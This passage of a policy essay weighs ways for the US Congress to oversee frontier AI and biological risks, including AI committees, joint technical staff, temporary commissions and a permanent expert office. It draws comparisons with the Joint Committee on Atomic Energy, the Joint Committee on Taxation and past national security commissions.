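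Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). The committee would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, though no joint committee today has the formal right to send a bill to the floor. Existing committees would oversee the AI industry more closely. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

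In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues for a joint select committee instead. The center's main worry is AI that speeds up its own improvement by carrying out AI research. A committee focused on that danger could start with a clearer task than Gallego's, but it might have no reason to ask whether DNA sellers check their orders.

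Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, and Democrats who are due to become chairs in January objected to a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Chairs have their jurisdiction to protect, but they can also make the practical argument that their committees can start work in January, while a new one would first have to find members and staff.

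A new AI committee would not add much just by having subpoena power, because Congress will have plenty of other committees able to demand documents. Democrats will control both chambers and their committees' subpoenas from January 3, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have already promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, wants a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. An AI committee would add something if it spent its time on questions that no scandal had raised, such as how developers test for biological risks.

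It should also do most of this in public. Schumer held his 2023 forums behind closed doors, which *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls a consequential mistake. If a developer's claims appear in a public transcript, outside experts such as virologists can point out errors in them. Executives may speak more frankly in private, however, and some details about pathogens should stay secret.

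### What happens in January

On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen, the joint committee's most prominent supporter, therefore lost his chance to put it on the agenda. Elissa Slotkin, who also wants a joint committee, had backed him. Schumer's office told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming chairs on comprehensive legislation. That suggests the existing committees will act first, though it doesn't rule out a new one.

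A Senate select committee would probably need Republican support. The Senate can create one with a simple resolution, but ending debate on a contested resolution normally takes 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers.

The House can move faster because a majority can create a select committee in the rules it adopts on the first day. Democrats did this for climate change in 2019, but the committee could not report bills or issue subpoenas. It published a plan with roughly 700 recommendations in 2020, and by its own count more than 300 had become law by the end of 2022. Other committees would probably have pursued many of these anyway. Republicans ended the committee when they won the House, as they had ended an earlier one in 2011. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce when Democrats created the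 earlier committee, had dismissed such committees as useless.

Even a successful AI committee would not control the floor, so a bill on AI testing could have excellent experts behind it and still die because party leaders never scheduled a vote. Popli reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026) that Van Hollen wanted to change Senate procedures so that opposition from powerful companies could not stall bills. This change would address incentives more directly than a new committee would.

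### The committee that had everything

Today's proposals come close to, but don't match, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear technology from 1946 to 1977. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. It is the only joint committee to which Congress has given lasting power to send bills to both chambers. Because the same members wrote the bills for the House and the Senate, the two versions rarely conflicted.

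The committee also had the knowledge and access that Congress lacked with Golden Dome. It employed specialists with security clearances. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and later licensed reactors, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Congress later required the agency to seek the committee's authorisation for its annual spending.

This kind of committee could work very well. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with little to prevent someone from using them without permission. At one base, a single American soldier with a rifle was guarding them. The committee pressed the new Kennedy administration to act, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks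 for the weapons in Europe. Engineers were already working on such locks, so the committee deserves only part of the credit. Still, few legislators today could join an inspection like that, understand what they saw and get a president to fix it.

The committee did worse with nuclear power, which it was supposed to promote as well as oversee. In 1957 it produced a law that limited total compensation for a reactor accident to $560 million, because insurers would not cover the whole risk and companies would not build reactors without protection. The law left the public to bear the cost of any damage above that limit.

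That year the Atomic Energy Commission had published a study of the damage a severe accident might do. When it revised the study in the mid-1960s, the new calculations suggested the damage could be considerably greater. The agency told the committee this in a 1965 letter but did not publish the work until 1973, and the committee didn't force it to publish sooner. By then critics saw the committee as part of the industry. Congress split the agency in 1974, to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, and abolished the committee three years later.

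The committee had expertise, clear responsibility and access to secret information, but its members still had reasons to overlook dangers. Some represented states with large nuclear sites, and all gained importance as the industry grew. The locks improved safety and also helped the programme by making it easier to keep weapons in Europe, whereas a frightening accident study threatened the programme.

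An AI committee could develop the same problem. Its members might come from states with many data centres or receive donations from AI companies, and their committee would become less important if the industry shrank. Voters are more worried about AI than they were about reactors in the 1950s, which should help for as long as the worry lasts. Rotating the members and letting other committees review the bills would also help. The referrals that Obernolte was willing to accept would slow his committee down, but they would give outsiders a chance to notice rules that mainly suited the industry.

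The atomic committee could also get information more easily. In 1946 the government owned almost everything to do with nuclear energy, so a disclosure rule for one agency covered nearly the whole subject. Private companies own the most important AI test results, so a similar rule for AI would have to bind them too.

### Sharing the experts

Committees can share experts while keeping control of their own bills, as they do for taxes. The Joint Committee on Taxation, created in 1926, has ten members drawn from the two chambers' tax-writing committees, and it cannot report bills. It is useful mostly because of its staff of economists, lawyers and accountants, who serve both parties in both chambers. They help members, often in confidence, turn ideas into workable provisions, and they estimate how much revenue each provision would raise or lose.

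Two legal powers make this staff hard to ignore. The committee can obtain confidential tax returns, so its economists don't have to rely on the figures the Treasury chooses to provide. Since 1974, the official cost of a tax bill has also been based on the committee's revenue estimates, and a bill's supporters can't substitute a more favorable estimate from a think tank. If a bill breaks budget rules under the committee's estimates, its supporters may have to find more money or more votes.

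For AI and biology, a joint staff of this kind could answer the same question for every committee that handles part of a bill. Suppose the Senate banking committee wants to exempt small AI models from export controls, and the commerce committee is considering exempting them from testing. The same specialist could tell both committees that a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. At present, each committee would have to find this out for itself.

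The tax model would only partly work for AI and pathogens. Taxes have one main committee in each chamber, so the staff know whom they serve and have worked with them for decades, while AI and pathogens involve at least eight committees. A bill's effect on safety also can't be expressed as a single number, as its effect on revenue can. Congress could require a short statement of how a bill would affect certain severe risks before a committee approves it, but a hurried committee might complete the statement without much thought. Even good estimates have limited influence, since Congress often passes tax cuts knowing what they will cost.

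A shared staff would improve legislators' knowledge more than it would improve their incentives. It would also be quicker to create than a powerful committee, because nobody would have to give up jurisdiction. Chairs who object to an AI committee may find a shared staff the most acceptable option.

### Temporary commissions

A legislature can also get expert advice by appointing a commission and acting on its report. In October 2026, Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for American Progress, proposed one for AI in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). The commission would include leaders of the technology, commerce and national security committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent specialists. It would produce its first report in six months.

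The commission would examine what the government can already do and what it urgently needs to build. It would also consider the duties of developers and of companies that use their models, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which international agreements matter most. Baird would have Congress require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies straight away rather than wait for all the answers.

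Baird cites the country's experience after September 11. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, set up a task force on sharing information about terrorists. The task force had a plan within six months, and agencies began to adopt parts of it before the official 9/11 Commission finished. Baird is describing her own organisation's success, but the example shows that a small group can work quickly when officials want its help. Congress adopted much of the 9/11 Commission's advice on intelligence agencies but resisted its advice on congressional committees.

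Six months is very fast for a commission that Congress creates. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in August 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took even longer, from December 2021 to April 2025. Both timelines are far too slow for frontier AI, though both commissions also published shorter reports along the way.

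Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member AI commission, which included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology, but their companies stood to gain from government spending on it. The commission held its meetings in private until a federal court ruled in 2020 that it had to follow the law on open meetings.

Congress put some of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's early recommendations into the defence authorisation act for 2021, including a committee of senior Pentagon officials on emerging technology. The commission also made a much larger recommendation, to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. Schumer's group of senators was still calling for that in 2024.

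The biotechnology commission was better placed to influence Congress, because four of its 12 members were sitting legislators. It made 49 recommendations and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The defence authorisation act for 2026 adopted some of its recommendations, including limits on federal purchases from foreign biotechnology companies that pose a security risk. But its members still have to persuade the appropriators to provide the $15 billion.

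The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, has the best record. About 25 of its 82 original recommendations became law in the annual defence act for 2021, including the creation of a national cyber director at the White House. Federal News Network has described how the commission's leading recommendations entered the bill.

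Four members of Congress sat on the cyber commission. Its chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, also sat on the armed services committees, and the commission turned many of its ideas into draft legislation. The legislators could therefore put proposals into bills themselves instead of relying on busy staff to read a long report. In 2025, a group that continued the commission's work judged that the government had fully carried out only about a third of the original recommendations, down from nearly half the year before. Some gains were lost when agencies cut staff, and by then the commission no longer existed to investigate.

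An AI commission would work best if it included sitting members of Congress from several committees, drafted bills, and had a small staff to follow up for a few years. However, most of the successes above passed through the defence bill, so they are a poor guide to other subjects. Congress passes that bill every year, but there is no similar annual bill for a rule on commercial DNA sellers. Members can try to attach such a rule to the defence bill, but the committees that normally handle health and commerce may object.

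### A permanent body for many threats

A commission on AI would also leave Congress without anyone to compare AI with other dangers. Suppose the president proposes $5 billion for missile defence and $500 million for detecting outbreaks. Congress would need someone to examine both plans, explain what an extra $100 million would achieve in each, and return to the question the next year. A permanent expert body, inside GAO or separate from it, could do this.

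The office's staff would need clearances for military, intelligence and biological secrets, and a legal right of access to the programmes they were studying. If the Pentagon refused access, it should have to explain why in writing to the defence committees within a few weeks. With such access, such an office could have checked the Pentagon's cost estimate for Golden Dome.

It would need budget information just as urgently. The law should give it the Pentagon's justification documents as soon as the committees receive them, along with equivalent figures for health, agriculture and homeland security. This right of access should also cover reconciliation money. Congress would have to write a separate disclosure rule for AI companies, perhaps covering severe incidents and tests for dangerous abilities. Sharing would need strict limits, since a file on how to remove a model's safeguards would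 itself be dangerous.

Funding is harder to protect. Congress could fund the office for five years at a time, so that an angry subcommittee could not close it by leaving it out of one annual bill. A later Congress could still cancel the money, but only by passing a law. Any member should also be able to ask the office for help, which would give it more defenders than OTA had.

Committees would then have to answer the body's reports. Each chamber could require one committee to hold a public hearing on the comparison and publish a reply within, say, 90 days. The reply would either explain why the committee rejected a recommendation or identify the bill that would carry it out. Another committee might have to write that bill, but its chair would at least receive a specific request. A majority could waive this rule at any time, so its value would depend partly on whether voters and journalists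 noticed the missing replies.

The table compares the main designs. It assumes that each body receives adequate staff and money, which is generous.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Divided responsibility | Access to information | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI select or joint committee without power over bills | Helps if it hires specialists | Brings hearings together, but not the laws | Small gain, since other committees can already issue subpoenas | Gives members a public role, but may end when the majority changes |
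| Committee with full power over AI bills | Large gain | Solves much of the problem for AI, but not for other threats | Large gain if companies must disclose test results | Members may start to protect the industry |
| Joint technical staff | Large gain | Gives every committee the same advice | Depends on its legal rights | Small gain, unless bills need its assessment |
| Temporary commission | Large gain that fades afterwards | Can study the whole problem, then hands it back | Depends on the law that creates it | Helps if sitting members have a stake in the result |
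| Permanent body for many threats | Large gain | Compares threats, but leaves the laws divided | Large gain with clearances and budget rights | Some gain if committees must reply in public |

Such a body would cost little compared with what it examines. At its peak, OTA cost roughly $264,000 a year per permanent staff member in 2019 dollars, including contractors and other costs. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so a 50-person office with the same cost per person would need about $17 million a year, or 2% of what GAO is due to receive for fiscal 2027. Paying enough to attract people from AI companies might double that. Finding them is the greater difficulty, because people who understand both frontier AI and virology, and are willing to go through a security clearance, will have other offers.

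Critics could fairly object that the office would give too much power to people nobody elected. The Congressional Budget Office has only advisory powers, yet its decisions can change what Congress does. In 1994 it applied budget principles as it understood them and decided that most of the insurance premiums in President Clinton's health plan should count as part of the federal budget. This made the plan look much more like a huge expansion of government, which helped the plan's opponents.

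With catastrophic risks, the experts' assumptions would matter even more. Suppose better DNA screening would reduce the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000. That would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. Better hospital ventilation might reliably save 300 lives a year for the same money, so screening looks better. But if the experts have overestimated the reduction by a factor of ten, screening saves only 100 lives a year and ventilation is the better choice. No record of past engineered pandemics can show which estimate is right, so whoever supplies the number could end up deciding how Congress spends the money.

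The law limits how much power Congress could give an expert body that answers to it. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give the power to carry out laws to an official it can remove. Such a body could therefore advise and investigate, but it couldn't block an AI model or cancel a weapon itself, so elected members would still have to vote on those decisions.

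Members would need to see how the advice depended on its assumptions. In the screening example, the office should publish both results and state the point at which the answer changes, which is a reduction of about one in 33,000. A member who thinks even this is too optimistic can then choose ventilation without disputing the biology. The office should let members decide questions such as how much to spend on people who haven't been born yet, since expertise in virology doesn't qualify anyone to settle them.

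Secret evidence makes this harder. If the office told Congress that a missile shield would fail but could not publish the reason, most members and all voters would have to trust it. Congress could reduce that problem by giving cleared staff from both parties the full analysis and paying a second cleared team to look for flaws in it before an important vote. Some of the reasoning would remain secret, as it did with OTA's missile-defence study, but people outside the office would have checked it for Congress.
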